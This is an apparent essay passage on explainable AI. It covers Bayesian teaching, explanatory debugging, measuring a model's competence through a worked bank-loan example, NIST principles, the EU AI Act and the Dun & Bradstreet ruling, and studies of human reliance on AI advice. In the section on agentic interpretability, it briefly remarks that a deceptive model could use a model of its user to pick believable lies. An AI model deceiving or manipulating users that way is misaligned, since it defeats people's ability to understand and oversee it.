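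Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every method of explanation contains a model of the learner, even if its designers haven't stated one. LIME and SHAP, for example, assume someone who can take in a list of weights and add them up. If this is right, a designer who starts from the computer has already made a guess about people, and Bayesian teaching makes that guess explicit enough to test. The designer still has to choose Θ, the fact to be taught, by learning from users which fact is worth teaching and checking the model to see whether it is true.

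In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. Participants saw a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label the AI had given it. One group received no help. Another saw four example images that the method had selected, along with saliency maps.

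| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions correct | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People without explanations mostly assumed that the AI would see what they saw, and so missed its mistakes. Explanations made people more suspicious, which helped overall because the AI was wrong about two thirds of the images. If people caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates with an AI that is right nine times out of ten, explanations would lower their overall score from about 80% to about 75%. Explanations might still be worth having if missing an error is much worse than a false alarm. The learner model in this experiment was a slightly altered version of the network that the researchers wanted to explain, not a model of a person. They chose it because such networks match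 human labels well.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, later built a learner model from data on people. Their theory is that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and then compare its saliency map with the one they would have drawn for each label. The researchers had one group predict the AI's labels without an explanation, and another outline the parts of each image that would justify each label. They combined both sets of responses using Bayes' rule to predict how a third group would respond to the AI's maps. Across 89 images, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with that group's answers, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. So a designer can measure how people read an explanation before relying on it. But the measurement describes the average participant, and an individual applicant may read the explanation very differently.

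### Explanation as a conversation

Both methods require the designer to know what the user thinks before explaining anything. Letting the user respond is a simple way to find out. The planning method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a user's question as an extra constraint. If the driver asks "Why not take the tunnel?", the system looks for a plan that uses the tunnel and can report if there isn't one. The question reveals the relevant belief, so the system doesn't need a record of all the driver's beliefs, but the driver does have to think of the question.

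Good human teachers also adjust to learners' responses. In experiments in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024), teachers changed their examples in response to learners' feedback, and learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they already knew. The Bayesian teaching formula leaves this out because it treats the learner as a passive recipient, but Yang, Folke and Shafto think it could be extended.

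A user's response can also change the system. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) call this explanatory debugging in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. The system explains each prediction, and the user explains any necessary corrections back to it. For example, if a program files an email under "work" because it contains the word "meeting", the user can tell it to ignore that word. Participants using a prototype understood the system 52% better than those using a traditional learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This was an early answer to one of the open issues on the 2019 list, how explanations could let users steer what a system learns.

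Explanatory debugging needs faithful explanations. If the program gave the word "meeting" as its reason for filing the email but had actually used the sender, telling it to ignore "meeting" would change nothing. The user would at least notice that the correction had failed, whereas an applicant reading a refusal letter has no such way to test whether the explanation is faithful.

A more ambitious idea is for the explainer and the listener to build the explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and gives more help where needed, while the listener's replies change what needs explaining. An applicant might ask why the bank refused the loan, learn that income decided it, and only then wonder whether a partner's income would count. A designer couldn't have collected that question from the applicant in advance, because the applicant didn't have it yet. The drawback is that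 there is no finished explanation to check before anyone sees it, so each new claim about the model has to be tested as it comes up.

Language models make such conversations practical. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it. During a long conversation, the system would build a model of the user and use this to improve the user's mental model of the system. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals. They hope, among other things, that people could learn concepts that a model has and humans lack, so that they don't fall further behind as models improve.

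The proposal is more convincing for teaching concepts than for explaining decisions. Someone who learns a new way to judge chess positions from a model can try it out in games. But when a model explains why it gave a particular answer, the doubts about language models' self-reports apply, and further conversation doesn't remove them. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach gives up some completeness, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. A good model of the user would also help a deceptive system choose the lies that the user is most likely to believe.

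Kim and colleagues also admit that the approach is hard to evaluate, because the person's responses are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations and may learn different things. One possible test is whether people predict the model's answers to new questions better after the conversation than before.

### Separate tools for developers and users

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the attempt to explain opaque models to their users has failed and that researchers should stop trying to repair it. They criticize post-hoc explanations, especially those that substitute a simpler model or a list of important features for the original model.

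One of their premises, which Naveed and colleagues also describe, is that an explanation must be either faithful but too hard for users to follow, or simple but incomplete or false. This dilemma affects many attempts to explain a whole model, but it doesn't affect a single true statement such as "Credit history never changes the bank's decision".

They also present a logical paradox. Its first half resembles Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Its second half is that if a simple model doesn't match the original completely, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on for ever. The second half doesn't follow. A street map leaves out most of the city, and nobody needs another map to explain the omissions. Similarly, someone who knows that LIME's formula for the bank is 2.5 points off in every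 case doesn't need a third model.

A sounder premise is that facts about a model are easy to mistake for facts about the world. For example, a credit model might use age only to remove the effects of age from other figures. An attribution method could then mark age as important, even though age on its own does not predict who will repay. An applicant or a loan officer would probably conclude, wrongly, that it does.

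Finally, Afroogh and colleagues argue that people can safely rely on things they don't understand. For decades, patients took acetaminophen (paracetamol) because clinical testing had shown that it worked, even though scientists didn't fully understand how. Similarly, specialists could test an AI system's outputs and certify the system, and everyone else could rely on the specialists they already trust.

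Their alternative has four parts. Two concern this certification and the question of when an AI's output counts as scientific knowledge. The other two separate the starting points. "Model-centered interpretability" keeps tools such as SHAP and mechanistic interpretability for developers, who use them to debug and control models without claiming to explain the world. "User-sensible AI" fits systems to particular communities, with experts as go-betweens. For example, child development specialists would pass on a system's verified results to children, and doctors would do so for patients, as guidance they can use rather than an account of the computation.

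A person harmed by a system may need to know something about how it computed its decision. Suppose a panel of experts certifies the bank's model because most of the people it approves repay their loans, but a refused applicant suspects that their postcode counted against them. The certificate covers only the model's general performance, so it can't show whether the postcode affected this decision. The comparison with medicine fails here because a patient who takes a painkiller hasn't been rejected under a rule they might want to challenge.

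Sheh and Monteath suggest that people who need a system's true reasons, for an investigation or a legal check, may also be the easiest to explain things to because they are strongly motivated to understand. An applicant preparing an appeal has a similar motive. Afroogh and colleagues list contesting wrong decisions among the purposes of the explanations they criticise, but certification doesn't serve that purpose. They also recommend tamper-proof audit trails, which record what the computer did, for systems in which several AI agents work together.

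They argue that having experts check explanations before users see them would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a fair objection if the explanation is an unfaithful stand-in for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a single claim that an expert can test, such as whether changing the postcode would have changed the result.

They could also reply that an auditor would find the postcode rule with the developers' tools, and an adviser would then tell the applicant. This would work, but the applicant would be getting a fact about the computation, chosen because they needed it. The separation would then limit who does the analysis, but not what the applicant may learn. The applicant would also depend on having an adviser. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts could cause delays, give powerful interests control over access, and divide people who can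 reach a certified expert from those who can't. Someone whose income is too low for a loan may well be unable to reach one.

### What each proposal has to know

The proposals need different kinds of access to the user's mind and to the machine's model:

| Proposal | The user's mind | The machine's model |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | The user's beliefs, in the planner's own language | An explicit model of actions, costs and goals |
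| Bayesian teaching | How the learner draws conclusions from examples | Enough of its behaviour to establish the fact to be taught |
| Explanatory debugging | Only what the user tells the system | Real reasons that the user can change |
| Agentic interpretability | The language model's guesses about the user | Accurate reports by the language model about itself |
| Separate tools | Experts' knowledge of the people they serve | Internal access for developers, test results for everyone else |

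Guesses about users are often wrong. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Jisu Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an AI agent that has suggested social contacts to more than 11,000 users of an online master's programme. SAMI extracts facts about users from their posts, and users frequently asked for corrections. For example, when a user writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI records Seoul as their current location. The researchers propose a design in which the user points out the mistake, and the agent traces the step where it went wrong, changes its record and tells the user what it has changed.

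This remedy works because users know where they live. They don't know how the machine reaches its decisions, so if a bank's chatbot wrongly told an applicant that their postcode had played no part in the refusal, the applicant could not correct it, however long the conversation lasted.

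## Explaining a decision and explaining a competence

The bank's loan officer needs something different from what the applicant needs. The model recommends approving or refusing each application, and the officer has to decide when to follow its recommendation. A true reason for each recommendation helps only if the officer can use it to judge how likely the recommendation is to be right.

### What a competence is

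A competence is a system's chance of success on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions:

competence = P(success | class of tasks, conditions)

"The model is right about 94% of this bank's applicants with long credit histories" is a claim about competence, provided that someone has defined "right". Here it means approving a person who repays or refusing one who would have defaulted. "The model is good at credit decisions" is too vague to be a claim about competence.

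A bank doesn't normally learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. So suppose that, as an experiment, this bank lends to 1,000 applicants in a row, whatever the model recommends, and waits to see who repays.

| Model's recommendation and result | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, and the person repaid | 576 | 90 |
| Approve, but the person defaulted | 24 | 10 |
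| Refuse, and the person defaulted | 176 | 50 |
| Refuse, but the person repaid | 24 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

The model was right about 752 of the 800 people with long histories (94%) and 140 of the 200 with short ones (70%). The loan officer also judged every applicant, without seeing the model's recommendation, and was right about 88% of the long histories and 78% of the short ones. The bank can now compare three policies:

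| Policy | Right, long history | Right, short history | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 752 | 140 | 89.2% |
| Never follow the model | 704 | 156 | 86.0% |
| Follow it only for long histories | 752 | 156 | 90.8% |

An officer who knows where the model is weak can rely on it appropriately, and makes 16 fewer mistakes per thousand applicants than one who always follows it and 48 fewer than one who ignores it. The improvement over always following the model is small, but it requires nothing more once the bank has the figures.

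What counts as success depends on who is asking, even when the numbers come from the same test of the same model. A manager worried about bad loans will notice that 90 of the 100 people with short histories whom the model approved repaid. A reliable borrower with a short history will care more that the model would have refused 50 of the 140 people like them (36%), compared with only 4% of reliable borrowers with long histories.

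### Confidence, averages and global accounts

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, as the image classifier did when it labelled a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.93 are right about 93% of the time. If the bank's model gave every recommendation a confidence of 89.2%, it would be perfectly calibrated across these 1,000 applicants, but the officer could not use that confidence to tell a strong recommendation from a weak one. A confidence that varied from case to case might be more useful, but the bank would still have to check it against results for each class of applicant.

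An average benchmark score is also a poor guide, because it depends on the mix of applicants. The model's average (89.2%) is higher than the officer's (86%), so the bank might let the model make every decision. But if the bank opens a branch near a university, where only 20% of applicants have long histories, and both remain as accurate with each group as before, the model will be right 74.8% of the time and the officer 80%. The model has the higher average only where more than about 57% of applicants have long histories.

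The 70% figure may not hold at the new branch either, because students with short histories may differ from the people with short histories in the experiment. A claim about competence therefore has to include the conditions under which it was tested.

A global explanation describes how a whole model works. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrast global explanations with local ones, which cover one decision or a limited set of decisions. The table of the bank's four possible scores is a perfect global explanation, but nobody could work out the 94% or the 70% from it, because those figures also depend on who repays. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a system can correctly describe how it reached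 a wrong decision.

A global account is still useful for classes that nobody has tested. An officer who knows that the model uses only present income can guess that it will do badly with trainee doctors, whose pay will soon rise. The officer would not be able to guess this from a list of percentages for long and short histories. A good explanation of a competence therefore includes both the figures and some account of why the system does better on some classes than on others.

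### Whether explanations of decisions add up

Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations a user needs to understand a system. They raise the question while discussing a commercial risk, since someone who collects enough explanations may be able to reconstruct a company's secret model. In the bank's case, a few explanations would be enough to reconstruct the whole rule for who gets a loan, but even a very large number might not be enough to learn the model's competence.

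Suppose two applicants have low incomes, but one has a long credit history and the other a short one. The model recommends refusing both, and the bank can truthfully tell both that their income is too low and that a high income would have been enough. The Shapley values for the decision, with the best possible applicant as the reference, are also the same for both, with the whole effect assigned to income and none to history. Yet in the experiment the model was right in 88% of its refusals of people with long histories and only 50% of its refusals of people with short ones. The officer can't learn from either explanation that the model's refusal of the second applicant is no more reliable than a coin toss.

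The explanation may even draw the officer's attention away from the relevant fact. Credit history made no difference to the decision, so a faithful explanation will omit it or give it a score of zero. But the officer should look at credit history to decide how far to trust the model.

Even after reading a hundred explanations and learning the rule by heart, the officer won't know how often it is right, because that depends on whether people repay. If the officer also gets the repayment records, he or she can count the model's successes without any explanations.

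Explanations can help the officer decide what to count, though. If a trainee doctor is refused a loan and the stated reason is a low income, an officer who knows how doctors' pay rises may suspect that the model is wrong about trainees in general. The suspicion comes from combining one explanation with knowledge that the model lacks. The bank can then check how other trainees' loans turned out.

### Finding a bad rule before counting its failures

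Someone who favours explaining decisions can reply that counting mistakes is slow. A loan may take years to go bad, and nobody wants to learn a self-driving car's weaknesses from its accidents. If the bank's program had the hidden postcode rule, one applicant's explanation listing the 15-point deduction would give a regulator enough reason to investigate, even before the bank had counted any mistakes.

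This is the best argument for using explanations of decisions to learn about competence. But whether an explanation reveals a bad rule depends on its type. In this example, of the four kinds of applicant from that postcode, only those with a high income and a short history, whose score falls from 50 to 35, would get a different decision if just their address changed. Applicants with a high income and a long history still get the loan with 65 points. Someone with a low income and a long history would get a true and helpful letter about their income that didn't mention the postcode. An attribution of the score that used a reference applicant from elsewhere would show the 15-point deduction for everyone in the postcode. So the kind of explanation that is less useful to most applicants is better at exposing this rule. Neither kind would reveal it to someone who saw only explanations for applicants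 from other postcodes.

The reader also has to recognise that the rule is bad. Refusing people because their income is low sounds reasonable, but half of those refusals are wrong when the applicant has a short history. A rule can also look bad and work well, like the credit model that used age only to remove the effects of age from its other figures. An explanation that looks wrong to an expert is a good reason to test the model on similar cases, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails, and an explanation that looks right is even weaker evidence.

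### Blind spots

One of Gunning and colleagues' general principles is that an explainable system should be able to explain its capabilities, as well as what it has done, is doing and will do next. Blind spots make a system's capabilities hard to explain because they may not show in the decisions people observe.

In normal business, the bank would see only the first two rows of the table, which cover the people it lent to. From its records, the model would appear to be right for 96% of people with long histories and 90% of those with short ones. The second figure is 20 points too high, because the 50 people the model wrongly refused never got the chance to repay. A faithful explanation of each approved loan would not reveal these wrongful refusals.

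The bank could find such people by lending to a random sample of those the model recommends refusing. In the experiment, the model recommended refusing 300 people, of whom 226 defaulted. Lending to one in ten of them would mean 30 loans and probably about 23 defaults. A bank might reasonably hesitate to take those losses, but unless it makes such loans, it will not know how many good customers it turns away.

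Errors in rare cases can go unnoticed even when the bank learns every result. If an officer checks 100 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. The mistakes may also be concentrated in one small group of applicants. If one applicant in a thousand is paid in a foreign currency and the model always makes the wrong decision about them, there is about a 90% chance that the officer's sample includes none of them.

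Gunning and colleagues were also thinking of solutions that a system can never find. Suppose a delivery company's navigation system has no ferries on its map. It sends the van by the ring road and explains, correctly, that this is the fastest route on its map. All its explanations will be faithful, but none will mention the ferry. A driver who has seen the ferry can expose the gap by asking why the route doesn't use it, but a driver new to the town wouldn't know to ask. Finding this kind of gap takes somebody who knows something about the task that is missing from the system.

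Reading the program sometimes shows more than any number of tests. Anyone who reads the bank's four scores can see that the model will never approve a person with a low income. A tester who tries 1,000 such people and sees 1,000 refusals can conclude only that approvals are very rare. However, almost nobody can tell from reading a large neural network that it will never produce a given result, so testing is usually the only option.

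### The four combinations

The two starting points and the two things to explain give four combinations, and the bank could use a different method for each:

| | Explaining a decision | Explaining a competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting from the computer** | Attribution: divide the applicant's score among the inputs | Error search: run the model on past cases with known results, and have software look for groups where it often fails |
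| **Starting from people** | Contrastive explanation: find out what result the applicant expected, then test which change would have produced it | Reliance guide: find out what the officer has to decide and can see, then measure the model and the officer on those kinds of case |

The reliance guide would contain advice such as "Follow the model for long histories, and judge short histories yourself." To write it, the designer needs to know the officer's accuracy as well as the model's. If the officer were right about only 65% of people with short histories, compared with the model's 70%, it would be better to follow the model for them too.

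An error search might find that the model does badly on a group nobody had thought to check, such as people paid in a foreign currency. It might also find that the model does badly whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs inside its neural network. This may be useful to a developer, but the officer can't see the pattern and so doesn't know when to be careful. The designer would have to look at the cases where the pattern occurs and find a description that the officer can apply, if there is one.

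The main argument for starting from the computer's model is that the real causes of an output lie in the computation. This argument is weaker for explaining a competence than for explaining a decision. The computation does not show whether a person who was refused a loan would have repaid it. Even the error search needs results from outside the computation.

The warning about convincing but false explanations still applies. If the bank wrote its reliance guide by asking officers where they think the model fails, it might record a few memorable mistakes and miss a common one. The bank therefore has to measure the model's competences, though people can choose which ones are worth measuring.

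Starting from users' needs matters more for explaining a competence than for explaining a decision, because a competence can't be measured as a single number until somebody has chosen the class, the conditions and the definition of success. A developer who makes these choices without asking anyone will probably pick whatever is easiest to compute, which is often the average.

### A machine that reports its own competence

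DARPA's XAI programme had treated the two kinds of explanation together, but DARPA began a separate programme on competence while XAI was still running. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which aimed to build systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. According to the announcement, a machine's competence varies with conditions such as weather and lighting, but the machine can't yet warn its users when this happens.

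According to DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the now completed programme, such a system would have information about what it had learned to do, the conditions under which it had learned it, the strategies it uses, and the situations in which those strategies apply. Its operators could use this information to plan missions, decide how much freedom to give the machine, and adjust its behaviour to the conditions. The summary does not report how far the programme achieved these aims.

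Jiangying Zhou, the programme's manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy but has done it fewer than 100 times. Both descriptions are full statements of competence because they include a task, the conditions and a success rate. They also show how much evidence supports that rate.

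Zhou leaves the choice to the passenger, but some arithmetic helps. Suppose the first car was right in 900 of 1,000 independent trials and the second in 98 of 99. The first car's true accuracy is then probably between 88% and 92%, and the second's between about 94% and nearly 100%. On these figures the second car is the better choice, despite its short record. The short record matters more for rare situations. If one trial in a hundred involves somebody pushing a bicycle, there is a 37% chance that the second car was never tested in that situation, whereas the first almost certainly was.

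CAML's explanations of competence mostly start from the computer, since the machine assesses itself, but the questions they answer come from people. Zhou wanted operators to find out when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which of several machines to use.

A self-assessment is useful because, unlike a printed table of test results, it can change from minute to minute. But it is also an output of the system, so it can be wrong. A car with a faulty rain sensor may report its dry-weather accuracy during a storm. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost will not count this as a failure unless it receives a correction from another source. The self-assessment is likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, because the system can fail to recognise that they are unfamiliar. Somebody therefore has to test the self-assessment against independent results, in the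 conditions in which people will rely on it.

### Knowledge limits in NIST's principles

Official bodies have also separated the two kinds of explanation, though not always under these names. Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that people intend or require to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
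- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The middle two correspond to the two starting points, and Phillips and colleagues note that they can pull against each other.

The knowledge limits principle is about competence. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird, because the apple is outside its domain. If the picture shows a bird but is so blurry that the system's confidence falls below a set threshold, it should report that it can't identify the species.

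In both cases the system applies its limits to one input at a time. The user learns that it can't identify this bird, but not how often it is right about finches in poor light. This might be enough for the loan officer. If the bank's model referred people with short histories to the officer, the two together would be right 90.8% of the time, and the officer would not need to know any percentages. But this works only if the model refers the right cases. A model that is confidently wrong about a reliable borrower with a low income will not refer that borrower to the officer.

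Phillips and colleagues also draw on guidance from the US Federal Reserve, which identifies two main sources of risk in using models. One is an error in the model, and the other is using a sound model incorrectly or beyond its limits. An explanation of a decision may help reveal an error in the model. But to avoid using the model beyond its limits, a bank has to know what those limits are, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of a decision may not include them.

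### What EU law gives to the bank and to the applicant

The EU's AI Act covers the two kinds of explanation in separate articles and gives them to different people. Both articles matter to the bank because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, is mainly about competence. A company that provides a high-risk system must supply instructions to the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. These must cover the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The purpose, according to *Recital 72*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its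 "strengths and limitations" are.

A provider that knew the bank's model was less accurate for short histories than for long ones could hardly satisfy Article 13 by reporting only that the model is right 89.2% of the time, because a short history is arguably a known circumstance that affects accuracy. But the duty to report on specific groups depends on what is "appropriate", and a provider that has never compared the groups has no difference to report. Article 13 also covers explanations of outputs where applicable, so it is not purely about competence.

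*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives people a right to an explanation of single decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

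So the bank receives the accuracy figures and the applicant receives the reasons. This makes some sense, since the bank has to decide when to rely on the model. But an applicant with a short history who wants to contest a refusal could use the fact that half of such refusals are wrong. Article 86 doesn't clearly entitle them to that information. However, Recital 171, in Springlex's copy of the Act, says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that it must enable them to challenge decisions effectively. A court that accepted this reasoning might decide that an applicant needs some information about the model's competence.

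*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in certain regulated products. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, a law firm's overview, advises companies to continue preparing. A system already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

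The amendment did not postpone Article 86. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without their own date, including Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can use it before then.

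In the meantime, an applicant can rely on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if the decision was fully automated. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The Austrian court hearing the case thought this information pointed to good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

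The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment therefore draws on both starting points, because the explanation has to match what the system did and the person has to be able to use it to contest the decision.

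Companies can't avoid this simply by claiming their method is secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that a company must give any allegedly protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

All of this concerns the decision about one woman, not how often Dun & Bradstreet's assessments are right. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have checked whether the company had applied its rule consistently. To find out whether the rule was good at identifying people who don't pay, she would also have needed to know which people on the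 list had paid their bills.

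## What explanations of decisions do for the people who get them

The woman in the Austrian case wanted an explanation so she could contest a decision someone else had made. Most experiments on explanations put people in a position closer to the loan officer's. Participants see an AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and make the decision themselves. If explanations help, the people who get them should decide better than those who see only the recommendation.

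### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to count two kinds of mistake: over-reliance, the share of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Both describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

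These two rates can mislead, because people may agree with a system by coincidence. Suppose the bank's model judges 70 of 100 applicants correctly, and an officer who never looks at its recommendations is right 70% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right. The officer will also make 9 of the model's 30 mistakes, and so will seem to over-rely on it 30% of the time when it is wrong.

To avoid this, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then showed them the recommendation and let them change their minds. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. If an officer was wrong about 20 applicants that the model got right, and then changed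 12 of those decisions, the officer's relative AI reliance is 60%. But deciding first also makes people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, so the results may not apply to an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

The definition also makes appropriate reliance depend on how each case turns out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI was "appropriate" in one case and not in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI whenever it is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. The bank's reliance guide ("Follow the model for long histories, and judge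 short histories yourself") is such a strategy. An officer who follows it relies on the model appropriately even in the 6% of long-history cases that the model gets wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance are still useful for comparing groups in an experiment, but nobody should expect either to fall to zero.

### How much an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much the information in it can improve a person's performance on a stated task. Defining the task means specifying the actions the person can take, the question they don't know the answer to, and a score for each combination of action and possible answer.

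Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right 70% of the time. Its explanation looks wrong to the user in 60% of its errors and in 10% of its correct answers. In 100 cases, the numbers would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks fine | 63 | 12 |
| Explanation looks wrong | 7 | 18 |

A user who follows every recommendation is right 70 times out of 100. A user who does the opposite whenever the explanation looks wrong is right 81 times (63 by following the recommendation and 18 by doing the opposite), so the explanation can raise accuracy by 11 percentage points.

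If the explanation looked wrong equally often for right and wrong recommendations, say 30% of the time, it wouldn't help users tell them apart. Rejecting those 30 recommendations would correct 9 errors but introduce 21 new ones, so users would do best to ignore the explanation.

It is also harder for an explanation to help when the system is more accurate. Suppose the system were right 90% of the time and its explanations looked wrong at the original rates, 60% of the time when it erred and 10% when it was right. Out of 100 answers, 6 errors and 9 correct answers would then look wrong, and rejecting all 15 would lower the user's accuracy from 90% to 87%. Rejecting suspicious answers from this system improves accuracy only if explanations look wrong more than nine times as often when it errs as when it is right. For the system that is right 70% of the time, a little over twice as often is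 enough.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that a researcher can estimate for a real task:

- theoretic value = R(file) − R(nothing)
- human-complementary value = R(file) − R(human decisions)
- behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the best average score an ideal reasoner could get from the information in brackets, and B is the average score real people get. "Nothing" means knowing only how common each outcome is, and "human decisions" are the decisions people make without the explanation.

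To continue the example, suppose the right answer is "yes" in 60% of cases. Someone who knew only this would always answer "yes" and be right 60% of the time, while an ideal reasoner who used everything in the case files could be right 90% of the time. People who see the recommendation but no explanation are right 74% of the time, and nobody could improve on their decisions without looking at the files. People who also get the explanation are right 77% of the time. The theoretic value is 90 − 60 = 30 points, the human-complementary value is 90 − 74 = 16 points, and the behavioural value is 77 − 74 = 3 points. People therefore gained only 3 of the 16 points by which their decisions could have improved.

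All explanations of a given task have the same theoretic value. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the whole file, and knows how its contents relate to the outcome, gains nothing from an explanation that a program calculates from that file and the model's prediction. The explanation only rearranges what the reasoner already has. Anyone who offers explanations is therefore assuming that people can't get everything useful out of the file on their own. That is surely true of a busy loan officer, but it means an explanation's value depends on who reads it.

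Guo and colleagues used their method to re-analyse two older experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their accuracy rose by 10 points when LIME highlighted the words that mattered to the model, by 8 when they saw similar reviews, and by 7 when the software highlighted random words. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 points to +1. The difference makes sense because people were poor at spotting fake reviews and had a lot to gain, whereas the explanations in the second experiment contained very little information that people hadn't already used.

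The result for random highlighting casts doubt on the idea that the content of the LIME explanations caused the effect. Random highlights contain no information about the model, and the margins of error for 7 and 10 points overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or makes the system look more competent.

### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people classified things and their answers were scored as right or wrong. People who received an AI's recommendation with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the recommendation alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outscore a randomly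 chosen person with only the recommendation about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation. The advantage of explanations over recommendations alone was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or set of examples) made no significant difference.

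When Haag removed five unusual results, the average hardly changed and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The near-zero average therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others.

Earlier studies had looked more encouraging partly because the AI in them was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would raise their scores. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, on product reviews and on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. They found complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but people did just as well without explanations, when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence in it. Explanations made people more willing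 to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

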